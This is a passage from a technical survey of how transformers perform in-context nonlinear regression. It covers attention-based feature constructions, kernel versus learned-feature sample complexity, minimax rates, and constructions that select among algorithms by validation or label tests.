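In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use attention to compute the features. The early layers use ReLU scores, and the last layer uses linear scores. The inputs are single numbers, and the features are either the powers 1, x, …, x^p or splines, which are piecewise polynomials.

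Each column also contains a code for its position in the prompt. With suitable weights, a ReLU head can use this code to make the score of every pair of columns zero or negative, except for one chosen pair. ReLU then sets the other scores to 0, leaving an inner product that the head can write wherever it is needed. To square x_i, a head lets column i attend to itself with the score x_i² + M and writes the result into a blank row. The constant M matters for products that may be negative, which ReLU would otherwise set to 0. A feed-forward layer subtracts M afterwards.

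Once a column holds all powers up to x^k, the next block can multiply x^k by each of them and reach x^{2k}, so the number of blocks grows logarithmically with the degree. The powers are exact, whereas a feed-forward network with ReLU units can only approximate multiplication and needs more layers for more accuracy. The bilinear layer of Sun and colleagues also multiplies exactly, so exactness is not an advantage over every feed-forward layer.

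Linear splines are simpler still. Their basic feature is a triangular bump,

$$B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),$$

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. Shifted and rescaled copies of this bump can form any continuous piecewise linear function with evenly spaced corners. Three ReLU heads compute the three terms, and no constant M is necessary because here the cut-off at zero is part of the feature. Hsu and colleagues therefore need only two attention layers, one to build the features and one to fit them, and no feed-forward layer. This model consists of attention alone and learns nonlinear functions, so the barrier for linear scores isn't a barrier for attention in general.

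Each head handles a single column, so the construction needs separate heads for every example. For degree-4 polynomials with 128 examples, the block that forms x³ and x⁴ has 258 heads. Linear splines on eight intervals need 3,483 heads. A feed-forward layer performs the same computation for all columns with one set of weights, regardless of prompt length. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized accuracy over efficiency in their construction.

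After the features are in place, the last layer takes one gradient step, rescaled by the inverse covariance of the features, much as in the single bilinear block. Hsu and colleagues bound the expected error of a model trained on N prompts. If polynomials of the chosen degree can represent the targets exactly, the bound is of order

$$\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{n\log(n^2N)}{N}} .$$

The first term is the error from the finite context, and the second is the error from the limited number of training prompts. The second term grows with n because longer contexts require more heads, and so more weights to train. Ignoring constants and logarithms, N must be about n³ for the second term to be as small as the first, or two million prompts for 128 examples. If polynomials fit the targets only approximately, the bound gains a further term that increasing n or N does not reduce. Splines have an advantage over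 high-degree polynomials because their features are less correlated and the inverse covariance amplifies errors less.

Hsu and colleagues trained three kinds of transformer on random degree-4 polynomials: one with ReLU layers followed by a linear layer, one with only linear attention, and one with only softmax attention. The ReLU and softmax models had similar errors throughout. The linear model was about as accurate when there were few examples or few training prompts, but it improved more slowly as either number grew. This fits the limit for linear attention, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because these models do not mask the query.

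The error fell at a rate close to 1/N with the number of training prompts, faster than the bound predicts. At 128 examples the models had only 16 heads per layer, and a version with four heads at every context length showed similar scaling. Models of this size can't contain the construction, which would need 258 heads in one block, so they must have learned the polynomials some other way, possibly through their feed-forward layers. Their success therefore supports the predicted rates but not the proposed mechanism.

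### Redesigning attention for each function class

An objection to kernel scores is that they tie the architecture to the task. If the score function fixes the space of functions, an engineer would have to choose new attention scores for each new class of targets. A feed-forward layer can instead learn new features while the attention layer stays the same.

The objection is partly valid for the optimality theorem of Cheng and colleagues, which requires the score function to match a label covariance that is unknown in practice. But their framework also covers ordinary softmax attention, and the exponential kernel in softmax is universal, so nonlinear scores don't require a special design. Often only the scale of the keys and queries has to change from one class of targets to another.

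That scale can be badly wrong if the training tasks are too narrow. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) applies a single softmax head, with the best weights for linear tasks in d dimensions, to nonlinear targets. These weights shrink the scores by a factor of √d, which keeps the softmax close to its linear range, and multiply the output by about √d to compensate. If the new target contains a constant, the softmax average reproduces it correctly, but the output scaling then multiplies it by about √d. With 100 input dimensions, a constant of 1 becomes a prediction of roughly 10. The model needs retraining, but not a new architecture. Learned features have the same weakness, because training only on linear tasks does not push a feed-forward layer to compute products.

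Kernel scores also need much less computation when there are many features. A polynomial of degree 4 in 20 variables has up to 10,626 terms. A feature-based network has to compute them all, either side by side or in successive blocks, whereas the score (1 + ⟨u, v⟩)⁴ covers the same functions with one inner product and one power. The exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so no layer of finite width can reproduce it exactly.

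Learned features have an advantage over a fixed kernel because they can be limited to those the target needs. The cubic target of Sun and colleagues needed only five nonlinear features, and a trained feed-forward layer can compute just those five. A fixed kernel gives some weight to every term it contains, so the model has to use the examples in the prompt to rule out the irrelevant ones.

Standard transformers combine the two mechanisms by applying softmax scores to features computed by earlier feed-forward layers. If m is the feature map and B is the matrix used for both keys and queries, the scores use the kernel exp⟨Bm(u), Bm(v)⟩. The space of functions depends on both the score function and the feed-forward weights, so identifying it in a trained model requires knowing both.

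## How many examples a fixed kernel needs: statistical theory

A transformer can run regression in a large space of nonlinear functions, but the prompt may not contain enough examples to identify the right function. Statistical theory relates the prediction error to the number of examples in the prompt, the number of training tasks and the dimension of the inputs. With a fixed kernel, the number of examples needed rises steeply with the dimension, and more steeply for more complicated target functions.

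### Nonlinearity before or after attention

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two one-layer models on the kind of target that Letey and colleagues studied. Each label is σ(z), where z is the component of the input along a direction a, and only a changes from task to task. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions.

Their kernel learner applies a fixed feature map h to every input, followed by linear attention with a trained matrix W:

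$$\hat y_q=h(x_q)^{\top}W\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,h(x_i)\Big).$$

After enough training, this is one functional gradient step with the kernel h(u)^⊤Wh(v). The features are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials on the sphere sorted by degree. The degree-1 harmonics are the coordinates, and the degree-2 harmonics are products of two coordinates and differences of squares.

The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the result, a single number, through a trained function:

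$$\hat y_q=\hat\sigma\Big(x_q^{\top}W\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i\Big).$$

Training first fits W without the nonlinearity, then freezes it and fits $\hat\sigma$.

### Why degree k takes about d^k examples

Let c_k² be the share of the target's variance that comes from polynomials of degree k. In the harmonic features, the degree-k component has

$$D_k=\frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1}\approx\frac{d^k}{k!}$$

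coefficients. The kernel learner estimates each of them by averaging the label times the feature over the n examples. As in the single bilinear block, the random inputs alone give each average a variance of about 1/n. The errors of all the coefficients add up to about D_k/n, while the component itself has size c_k². The estimate is therefore mostly noise until n reaches about D_k/c_k², which is of order d^k.

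Gu and colleagues proved a precise version for unlimited training data, noise-free labels and the same context length in training and use. In high dimensions, the error that remains in the degree-k component is

$$\frac{c_k^2}{1+c_k^2\,n/D_k}.$$

In the feature learner, the attention layer averages y_i x_i, a vector with only d coordinates whose mean points along a. About d/c_1² examples are enough to estimate this direction. The attention output has squared correlation r = c_1²n/(d + c_1²n) with z, and the trained function recovers a fraction r^k of the degree-k component. All degrees become learnable at the same context length, of order d.

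The table covers a case where d = 20 and the target's variance comes equally from degrees 1, 2 and 3. For each degree, it gives the context length at which the kernel learner has recovered half of that component, and the total error of both models at that length. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

| Degree | Coefficients | Examples to recover half | Kernel learner's error | Feature learner's error |
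|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 209 | 627 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1,520 | 4,560 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

To recover 90% of the cubic component, the kernel learner needs about 41,000 examples and the feature learner about 1,700. The kernel learner estimates the 1,520 cubic coefficients as if they were unrelated, although the 20 coordinates of a determine all of them.

The formulas are exact only in the limit of large d, but Gu and colleagues found that they closely match simulations at d = 16 for a target with linear and quadratic parts. At d = 16 the stages of the kernel learner overlap, and they separate into distinct steps only when d is much larger.

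More layers would help the kernel learner, but would not change roughly how many examples it needs. With noise-free labels and the features of degrees 1 to 3, exact least squares needs as many examples as there are coefficients, here 1,749. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier results that kernel methods need at least about d^P examples for a degree-P target of this type. Any method that uses only the information in the prompt needs at least about d examples.

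### Where the kernel learner does better

The feature learner depends on two properties of the tasks. The first is that σ has a linear component, because linear attention learns nothing from the context without one. Gu and colleagues assume that the coefficient of this component, c_1, is not zero, but in moderate dimensions a small c_1 is still a problem. With d = 20, 1,000 examples and a target that is 5% linear and 95% quadratic, their formulas give an error of 0.48 for the feature learner and 0.19 for the kernel learner.

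The second is that σ is the same in every task, so training can store it in $\hat\sigma$. If the quadratic component instead had a random sign in each task, the kernel learner's error would not change, because this learner re-estimates the quadratic coefficients from each prompt. The feature learner's readout, however, would average the two signs to zero and lose the component.

The amount of training data also matters. The kernel learner learns a matrix with one entry for each pair of features. For degrees 1 to 3 in 20 dimensions, that is about 3.1 million entries, compared with 400 for the feature learner. Gu and colleagues tested the effect in 32 dimensions, with 559 features of degrees 1 and 2 and prompts of 1,024 examples. They drew all training prompts from only 24 tasks and measured the error separately on these tasks and on new ones.

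| Training prompts | Tasks | Kernel learner's error | Feature learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Seen | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | New | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Seen | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | New | 0.657 | 0.354 |

With enough training prompts, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner on tasks it had seen, but it remained much worse on new ones. One likely reason is that 24 tasks cover at most 24 of the 559 feature directions, but up to 24 of the 32 input directions. The theory predicts that a larger pool of tasks removes the kernel learner's advantage on seen tasks. It also predicts that the kernel learner is ahead on new tasks only when training prompts are scarce, at around 1,024 prompts. This is the number of trainable entries in the feature learner, and the feature learner's error peaks there.

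The kernel learner also generalizes better to prompts longer than those in training. Additional examples always lower its error in the limit the theorem covers. The feature learner's readout is tuned to the amount of noise at the training length, so its error can rise when a longer prompt reduces that noise.

Only the formulas for context length have been proved. The predictions for limited training data and small task pools use the replica method, a well-established but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and assume that certain random quantities behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariance. Simulations matched these predictions well across a wide range of settings, although the main comparison used a single training run. All the results concern a single attention layer, and the feature learner's readout is trained separately on extra prompts, so they don't directly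 describe a deep transformer trained all at once.

### Smooth functions on a low-dimensional surface

When the target isn't a polynomial, its smoothness determines how many examples a kernel needs. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent α, for α between 0 and 1, if its values at any two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points to the power α. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies such functions on a manifold, a smooth d-dimensional surface in a space that may have many more dimensions. Photographs of one object from different angles, for example, contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways.

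Their transformer computes the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the average of the labels with Gaussian weights of bandwidth h. It does so exactly, in five layers, but the number of heads grows with the number of examples. For unlimited training tasks, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from a trade-off in the choice of h. Averaging over a region of radius h blurs the function by about h^α, which contributes h^{2α} to the squared error. The region contains about nh^d examples, so random variation contributes about 1/(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^{−1/(2α+d)}, and substituting this value gives the rate.

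The exponent depends on the dimension of the surface, not that of the space around it, because all the examples lie on the surface. For α = 1 and a two-dimensional surface, the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For a 20-dimensional surface, the error falls as $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many. The constant in front of the rate can also grow as fast as $d^{d/2}$.

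Shen and colleagues describe their rate as minimax, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every function in the class. But the lower bound they cite is for noisy labels, and the labels in their prompts are noise-free. Their upper bound is correct, but a faster rate is possible for the problem they study. Copying the label of the nearest example gives a squared error of order $n^{-2\alpha/d}$, because that example is at a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$. On a two-dimensional surface with α = 1, this is $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for their rate.

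### The minimax rate with learned features

With noisy labels the rate is minimax, and Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, showed that a transformer can nearly reach it. In their model, a deep feed-forward network computes N features of each input and a single linear attention layer fits the labels. The class of targets also includes functions with smoothness α above 1, which roughly means that they have several derivatives. With T training tasks, the error is at most of order

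$$N^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{N\log N}{n}+\frac{N^2\log N}{T}.$$

The first term is the error from the part of the function that N features can't represent. The second is the error from estimating N coefficients from n examples, which also limits the kernel learner. The third is the error from learning the N × N attention matrix from T tasks. Choosing N of order $n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ balances the first two terms and gives the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. When there are too few training tasks, the third term dominates and longer prompts no longer help, as in the bound of Hsu and colleagues for polynomial features.

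Greater smoothness can compensate for higher dimension, because the exponent depends only on the ratio of α to d. In 20 dimensions, the exponent is 1/11 for a target with α = 1 and 2/3 for one with α = 20.

No fixed set of features reaches the minimax rate for functions that are rough in a few places and smooth elsewhere. This limitation applies to models that compute their features from each input separately, as Kim and colleagues' model does. They conclude that it applies to in-context learning in general, because the weights cannot change after training. That conclusion is too broad, since the feature learner's weights are also fixed, but it bases its prediction on a direction it gets from the prompt.

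### Achievable error and the algorithm behind it

The proofs of these upper bounds all have the same form. Each one constructs a transformer that runs a known statistical method, then considers the transformer in the same class with the lowest training loss. This second transformer's training loss can't be higher than the first's, so with enough training tasks its error on new tasks is about as low. The proof holds even if the two transformers work differently.

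Very different methods reach the same rate. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, use a third, local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the query. Their transformer computes the fit by gradient descent, in a number of steps proportional to log n. For α = 1 and d = 2, the three constructions compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the number of training prompts.

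| Method in the construction | Parameters | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on spline features | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{3/2}$ |
| Gaussian-weighted average | $n$ | $n^3$ |
| Local polynomial fit | $\log n$ | $n^{1/2}$ |

A trained transformer whose error falls at the minimax rate could be running any of these methods or a different one. The theorems also don't establish whether training finds a good solution. Ching and colleagues note that computing the exact minimiser is usually intractable, but that their result requires only a training loss close to the minimum.

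Experiments give some reason to doubt that trained models follow the constructions. Ching and colleagues trained a 12-layer linear attention transformer on random smooth functions in three dimensions and compared it with a local cubic fit tuned by cross-validation. With 15 to 35 examples, both methods' errors fell similarly, but the transformer's was lower. The transformer had the advantage of having trained on the distribution of functions used in the test.

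Shen and colleagues compared the attention scores in a trained model's last layer with a Gaussian kernel on a sphere. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt and 0.67 with 32. This is weak evidence for their estimator, because any scores that decrease with distance would correlate with a Gaussian. The kernel in the comparison also had a fixed bandwidth, so a model that ran the estimator exactly but with a different bandwidth would show a correlation below 1.

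Error measurements are more useful for ruling algorithms out than for identifying them. If a model learns a cubic target from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs, it can't be using that kernel. For example, Oko and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression on tasks whose directions all lay in a small shared subspace. But the model could still be using a kernel that training has adapted to the subspace.

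Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) point out in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that minimax bounds are also an imperfect standard for trained models. A minimax bound concerns the worst function in a class, while the in-context loss is an average over tasks and can be much lower. Ma and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on the average loss under particular distributions of smooth functions, and it has the same exponent as the minimax bound.

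To prove their upper bound, they show that a large enough softmax transformer with enough training data approximates the Bayes predictor, and then analyse how fast that predictor's error falls, without relying on any specific algorithm. When the training tasks mix several levels of smoothness, the same transformer achieves the best rate for each prompt's level without taking that level as an input.

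## Constructions in which one transformer chooses among algorithms

The transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse adapts to the smoothness of the function behind each prompt. The kernel construction of Cheng and colleagues can't adapt in this way, because its prediction is linear in the labels. It has the form

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_q)\,y_i ,$$

where no label affects the coefficients a_i. Softmax normalisation and additional heads change the coefficients but not the form.

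A predictor of this form cannot estimate how noisy the labels are. Suppose y = wx plus noise, where w is standard normal and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in half the tasks and 2 in the other half. The prompt has two examples, and both they and the query have x = 1. If the labels are 1 and 1, their agreement is evidence of low noise, and the Bayes predictor gives 0.97. If the labels are 3 and −1, their average is the same, but a gap of 4 is practically impossible at the low noise level, so the Bayes predictor shrinks the average much more, to 0.33. In the kernel construction, two examples with the same input have the same coefficient, so the prediction depends only on the sum of the labels, which is 2 in both cases. The best prediction such a network can make is 0.50 for both prompts.

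### Gradient descent with labels in the scores

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses ReLU attention whose keys and queries can depend on the whole column, including the label. Each column also stores a parameter vector w, which starts at zero, and a flag that is 1 for examples and 0 for the query. The kernel construction keeps only residuals, so it has no parameter vector.

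Let ℓ(s, y) be the loss when the model outputs s = ⟨w, x⟩ and the label is y, and let ℓ′ be its derivative with respect to s. A gradient step on the average loss is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell'(\langle w,x_j\rangle,\,y_j)\;x_j .$$

This is a sum over the examples, so attention can compute it if the scores supply ℓ′. To do this, the construction approximates ℓ′ by a sum of ReLUs,

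$$\ell'(s,y)\approx\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_m s+\beta_m y+\delta_m),$$

and gives each term its own head. In head m, the query vector contains α_m w, β_m and δ_m, and the key contains x_j, y_j and 1, so their inner product is the argument of the ReLU. The value is x_j multiplied by −ηc_m, which the layer adds to w. A large negative term in the query column's score, switched on by the flag, makes the ReLU return 0 there and so keeps the placeholder label out of the sum.

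The heads use ReLU as a building block for other functions rather than as a measure of similarity, so it doesn't need to be a valid kernel here. For the squared loss ½(s − y)², two heads are enough and the result is exact, because the derivative s − y equals ReLU(s − y) − ReLU(y − s). The stored w then takes the same values as the implicit slope in the linear construction. A last layer with two heads multiplies w by the query, so L gradient steps take L + 1 layers.

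When the ReLUs only approximate ℓ′, each layer introduces a small error. If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2 divided by the loss's largest curvature, an exact gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart, so later layers do not amplify earlier errors. If each layer adds an error of at most e to w, the total error after L layers is therefore at most Le. The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimiser of bounded size and that the ReLU approximation is accurate over the range w can reach.

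With the squared loss, the ReLUs cancel, so w and the prediction remain linear in the labels after any number of steps, even though the labels enter the scores. Other losses make them nonlinear in the labels, but choosing between algorithms takes further layers.

### From least squares to two-layer networks

Bai and colleagues used this mechanism to build transformers that implement several standard algorithms. The table shows how the size of each construction grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. It omits constants and logarithmic factors in the number of heads. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss.

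| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares and ridge regression | κ log(1/ε) | At most 3 |
| Logistic regression and related models | κ log(1/ε) | 1/ε² |
| Lasso | 1/ε | 2 |
| Gradient descent on a two-layer network | 2 per step | 1/ε² |

Ridge regression needs a third head to shrink w at each step. With κ = 10, the theorem gives 140 layers for an error of one thousandth of the largest prediction it allows. The Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. After each gradient step, a feed-forward layer handles this penalty by moving every coefficient a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero.

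The head count for logistic regression is much higher than necessary. It comes from a general result on approximating smooth functions, which gives a count on the order of 10,000 for ε = 0.01. But the derivative of the logistic loss is sigmoid(s) minus the label, and a piecewise linear curve with 22 segments matches the sigmoid to within 0.01 for s between −10 and 10, so about 25 heads are enough.

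Gradient descent on a two-layer network is the most relevant of these algorithms for nonlinear targets. The network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\,r(\langle v_k,x\rangle)$$

with a smooth activation function r, and the stored vector now contains every u_k and v_k. One attention layer computes the network's output for each example, and the feed-forward layer after it computes the derivative of the loss. A second attention layer adds up the gradient, and a second feed-forward layer brings the parameters back into a permitted range. Since the v_k change from prompt to prompt, the transformer adapts the features themselves to the examples. With a fixed kernel, or with features from earlier feed-forward layers, only the coefficients adapt.

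The guarantee is much weaker here because the loss is not convex. A small error can push the descent onto a different path, and the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the step size is 1 divided by the largest curvature, the bound after ten steps is about 1,000 times the error of one step, compared with 10 times in the convex case. The transformer may still find a good solution on its own path. Bai and colleagues prove that, for step sizes up to the one above, inexact descent reaches a point where the gradient is small, though the approximation error limits how small.

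The theorem's starting point is also a problem, because it sets every parameter to zero, where all K hidden units have the same gradient. The units stay identical at every later step, so the network is no more expressive than one with a single hidden unit. If r(0) = 0, as for the hyperbolic tangent, the gradient at zero vanishes and the parameters never change. This is easy to fix by starting the columns with unequal values, since the construction for a single step works from any parameter vector.

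### Selection on held-out examples

Bai and colleagues call their main selection mechanism post-ICL validation (ICL is in-context learning). It fits each candidate on some of the data and measures its error on the rest, as a statistician does when comparing models. The flag is now 1 for examples used in fitting, −1 for held-out examples and 0 for the query.

Separate groups of heads first run the K candidate algorithms in parallel on the fitting examples. Every column, including the columns for the held-out examples and the query, then contains the K predictions f_1(x), …, f_K(x) for its own input. Three more layers select among the algorithms.

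An attention layer computes the validation losses. For the squared loss, it uses two heads per candidate f_k, with scores ReLU(f_k(x_j) − y_j) and ReLU(y_j − f_k(x_j)). Their values are f_k(x_j) − y_j and y_j − f_k(x_j), respectively, so the two heads' contributions add up to the squared error. The flag restricts the calculation to the held-out columns. For each candidate, the layer writes V_k, half the average squared error, into every column.

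The feed-forward layer that follows measures how far each candidate falls behind the others,

$$g_k=\sum_{l\ne k}\mathrm{ReLU}(V_k-V_l),$$

which is zero for the best candidate. The next feed-forward layer converts this gap into a number between 0 and 1, $u_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-g_k/\gamma)$, where γ is a fixed tolerance. A candidate whose gap is γ or more gets 0.

The last attention layer divides a total weight of 1 among the candidates in the order the columns store them. Candidate 1 receives u_1, candidate 2 receives u_2 or whatever is left if that is less, and so on until none remains. The output is the weighted sum of the candidates' predictions. To multiply a weight by a prediction, the layer puts one in the key and the other in the query.

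For example, suppose one-dimensional ridge regression is run with penalties 0.2 and 0.5, and that x² averages 1 and xy averages 1.2 over the fitting examples. The estimated slopes are then 1.2/(1 + 0.2) = 1 and 1.2/(1 + 0.5) = 0.8, and the predictions at x = 2 are 2.0 and 1.6. The table shows the selection for two invented pairs of validation losses, with γ = 0.02.

| Validation losses | Gaps | u | Weights | Output |
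|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 and 0.220 | 0.080 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.225 and 0.220 | 0.005 and 0 | 0.75 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.9 |

When the losses clearly differ, the output is the better candidate's prediction. When they nearly tie, the output is a mixture, and in this example the slightly worse candidate gets three quarters of the weight because it comes first. Storing the candidates in the opposite order would give the better one all the weight and an output of 1.6. Because the weights depend on this order, they are not posterior probabilities. This does little harm, since every candidate with a positive weight has a validation loss within γ of the best.

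The example also shows that the output is no longer linear in the labels. If every label in the second row doubles, the losses quadruple and the larger gap becomes 0.02. The first candidate then gets no weight, and the output is 3.2. A linear predictor's output would double from 1.9 to 3.8.

For a convex loss, the selected predictor's expected loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most γ plus a term for sampling error in the validation losses. Bai and colleagues give this term as the largest difference between any candidate's validation loss and its expected loss. It should be larger by a constant factor of 2, because the validation loss can be too low for the chosen candidate and too high for the best one.

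A transformer can choose among any predictions it can write into its columns, including those of two kernels. The residual rows of Cheng and colleagues would simplify this. If each kernel has its own label row and the held-out columns never act as keys, a held-out column's entry after ℓ layers is its validation error, y − f_ℓ(x). Suppose the fitting examples are the parabola points (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the held-out example is (2, 4). The linear kernel predicts 0 there, with a loss of 8. The exponential kernel's prediction converges to 2.44, with a loss of 1.22, so the transformer would use the exponential kernel for the query. This would fill the gap that Kang and colleagues left when they proposed separate heads for each kernel, although it would select one kernel instead of using their weighted average.

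### Near-optimal prediction with mixed noise levels

Bai and colleagues applied validation to the problem from the start of this section in d dimensions. The inputs are standard normal, w has independent normal coordinates of variance 1/d, and each task draws its noise level from σ_1, …, σ_K. If the noise level were known, the Bayes predictor would be ridge regression with penalty dσ_k²/n. Since it is unknown, the Bayes predictor averages K ridge regressions, with the posterior probability of each noise level as its weight. These weights are proportional to

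$$\frac{\Lambda_k}{\sigma_k^{\,n-d}\,\det(X^{\top}X+d\sigma_k^2I)^{1/2}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y\|^2-\langle y,X\hat w_k\rangle}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big),$$

where Λ_k is the prior probability of level k, X has the example inputs as its rows and ŵ_k is the ridge estimate. A transformer that computed this average directly would have to approximate the determinant and the exponential. Validation avoids both.

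The theorem states that the validation transformer's expected loss exceeds the Bayes loss by at most a term of order (log K/n)^{1/3}. This holds at each noise level separately, where the Bayes loss is that of a predictor that knows the level. The exponent comes from choosing how many examples to hold out. Holding out m of the n examples increases the loss by about m/n because fewer remain for fitting, and the validation losses have errors of about √(log K/m). These two terms are equal when m is about n^{2/3}(log K)^{1/3}. With 1,000 examples and two noise levels, this gives 88 held-out examples and an excess loss of about 0.09, ignoring constants. Halving the bound requires eight times as many examples.

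Part of this drawback is avoidable. A statistician would usually refit the chosen model to all the data, but the construction keeps the fit from the reduced set. The transformer could run K further regressions on all the examples and apply the validation weights to those, but this would require roughly twice as many heads.

The guarantee is informative only if the number of dimensions d is comparable to the number of examples n. With d = 20, n = 1,000 and noise of 0.5, the loss of ridge regression with the right penalty is only about 0.0025 higher than if w were known exactly. Penalties chosen for a somewhat different noise level do almost as well, so a bound of 0.09 would hold without any selection. When d grows in proportion to n, the penalty continues to affect the loss as n increases, and the theorem then shows that a single transformer can nearly match the right ridge regression at every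 noise level.

Selection needs few additional components. For K candidates, the construction uses at most 3K + 1 heads per layer and K² + K + 1 hidden units in its feed-forward layers, or 13 heads and 21 units for four noise levels. The columns must be wide enough to hold K parameter vectors. Depth is the main requirement, because the number of layers grows in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest noise level.

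### Testing the labels

In the other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, a summary statistic of the prompt determines which algorithm supplies the output. In the main example, the transformer chooses between linear and logistic regression by checking whether every label is 0 or 1. Each label gets a score from two triangular bumps of height 1, centered at y = 0 and y = 1, that fall to zero at a distance ε on either side. Three ReLUs form each bump, so an attention layer with six heads can compute the average score over all the examples.

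A second layer turns this average into a switch S. It is 1 if the average is 1, it is 0 if the average is at most ½, and it rises linearly in between. Other heads compute both regressions, and the last layer outputs

$$S\,\hat y_{\text{logistic}}+(1-S)\,\hat y_{\text{linear}} .$$

With ε = 0.1, the labels 0.3, 1.7, −0.4 and 1.02 have scores 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.2, so the output is the linear regression prediction. If every label is 0 or 1, the output is always the logistic regression prediction. For continuous labels that rarely fall near 0 or 1, the probability that the logistic regression contributes to the output decreases exponentially with the number of examples. Other labels can produce a blend. For example, the counts 0, 1, 1 and 2 have an average score of 0.75, and the output is halfway between the two predictions.

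The test saves no computation, since the transformer runs both algorithms on every prompt. Unlike validation, it needs no held-out examples, so each regression can use the whole prompt. However, someone has to know in advance which statistic separates the tasks, whereas validation needs only a loss function.

Bai and colleagues also built a test for linear signal, which compares the squared length of the average of y_i x_i with two thresholds. If the signal is strong, the transformer outputs the least-squares prediction. If it is weak, the transformer outputs 0 and a flag showing that it abstained. On the two parabola points (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the average is zero, so this transformer would abstain even though the labels follow a simple curve.

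### Existence and training

As in the minimax results, the guarantee extends to the transformer with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. For mixed noise levels, Bai and colleagues bound the additional error from finite training data by a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K^3d^2}{\sigma_{\min}^4\,T}} ,$$

where T is the number of training prompts and σ_min is the smallest noise level, or 1 if that is lower. For two levels, 20 dimensions and σ_min = 0.1, the term falls to 0.1 only at about three billion prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

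With long prompts, a network that selects one of several ridge regressions gives nearly the same outputs as a network that averages them all, so a low loss doesn't show which of the two a trained model does.

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers that nearly matched the best predictor at two noise levels, with 20 dimensions and 20 examples. For noise of 0.1 in that setting, the formula in their theorem gives more than 10,000 layers, because the regression is badly conditioned and plain gradient descent converges slowly. The trained models must therefore reach their accuracy by a faster method than the proof uses, or with less precision than it requires.

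Bai and colleagues explain how the base algorithms and the label tests carry over to the causal attention used in language models, but they do not give a corresponding explanation for validation.

The training data can also determine which algorithm a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer trained on insufficiently varied sequences relies on a token's position and fails on some sequences unlike those in training. This result concerns copying tokens, not regression, but it shows that training may not produce a general algorithm even when the network can implement one.

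*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) compares a construction with trained models on sequences where each token depends on the token k places earlier, and k varies between sequences. The constructed three-layer transformer scores each candidate k by how well it explains the tokens so far, and its attention maps resemble those of standard transformers trained on the task. This resemblance is stronger evidence than a matching loss that the trained models use the same algorithm, although different computations can produce similar attention maps. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), how trained transformers in general select the correct rule is still an open question.

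## Trained models on mixed tasks: selection or averaging

A transformer trained on several task families could identify which family a new prompt comes from and apply that family's algorithm. Or it could average the predictions for all the families, weighting each by the family's posterior probability, as the Bayes predictor does. The constructions prove that a transformer can select an algorithm, but they don't show what training produces. For some mixtures the Bayes predictor has an exact formula, so researchers can compare a trained model with it directly.

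### One model for two noise levels

Bai and colleagues trained transformers on two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5, and these models nearly matched the best predictor for each level. A GPT-2-style model did so at every context length up to 40 examples, and with 20 examples it outperformed ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Two other models, each trained on a single noise level, were near-optimal at that level but worse at the other.

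A model that had learned one noise level perfectly would fail in the same way, because it would apply the wrong ridge penalty. With as many examples as dimensions, the large-dimension limit gives an expected error of 0.39 at noise 0.5 for the right penalty, and 1.18 for the penalty suited to noise 0.1. Predicting 0 every time would give 1. (These figures leave out the label noise itself.)

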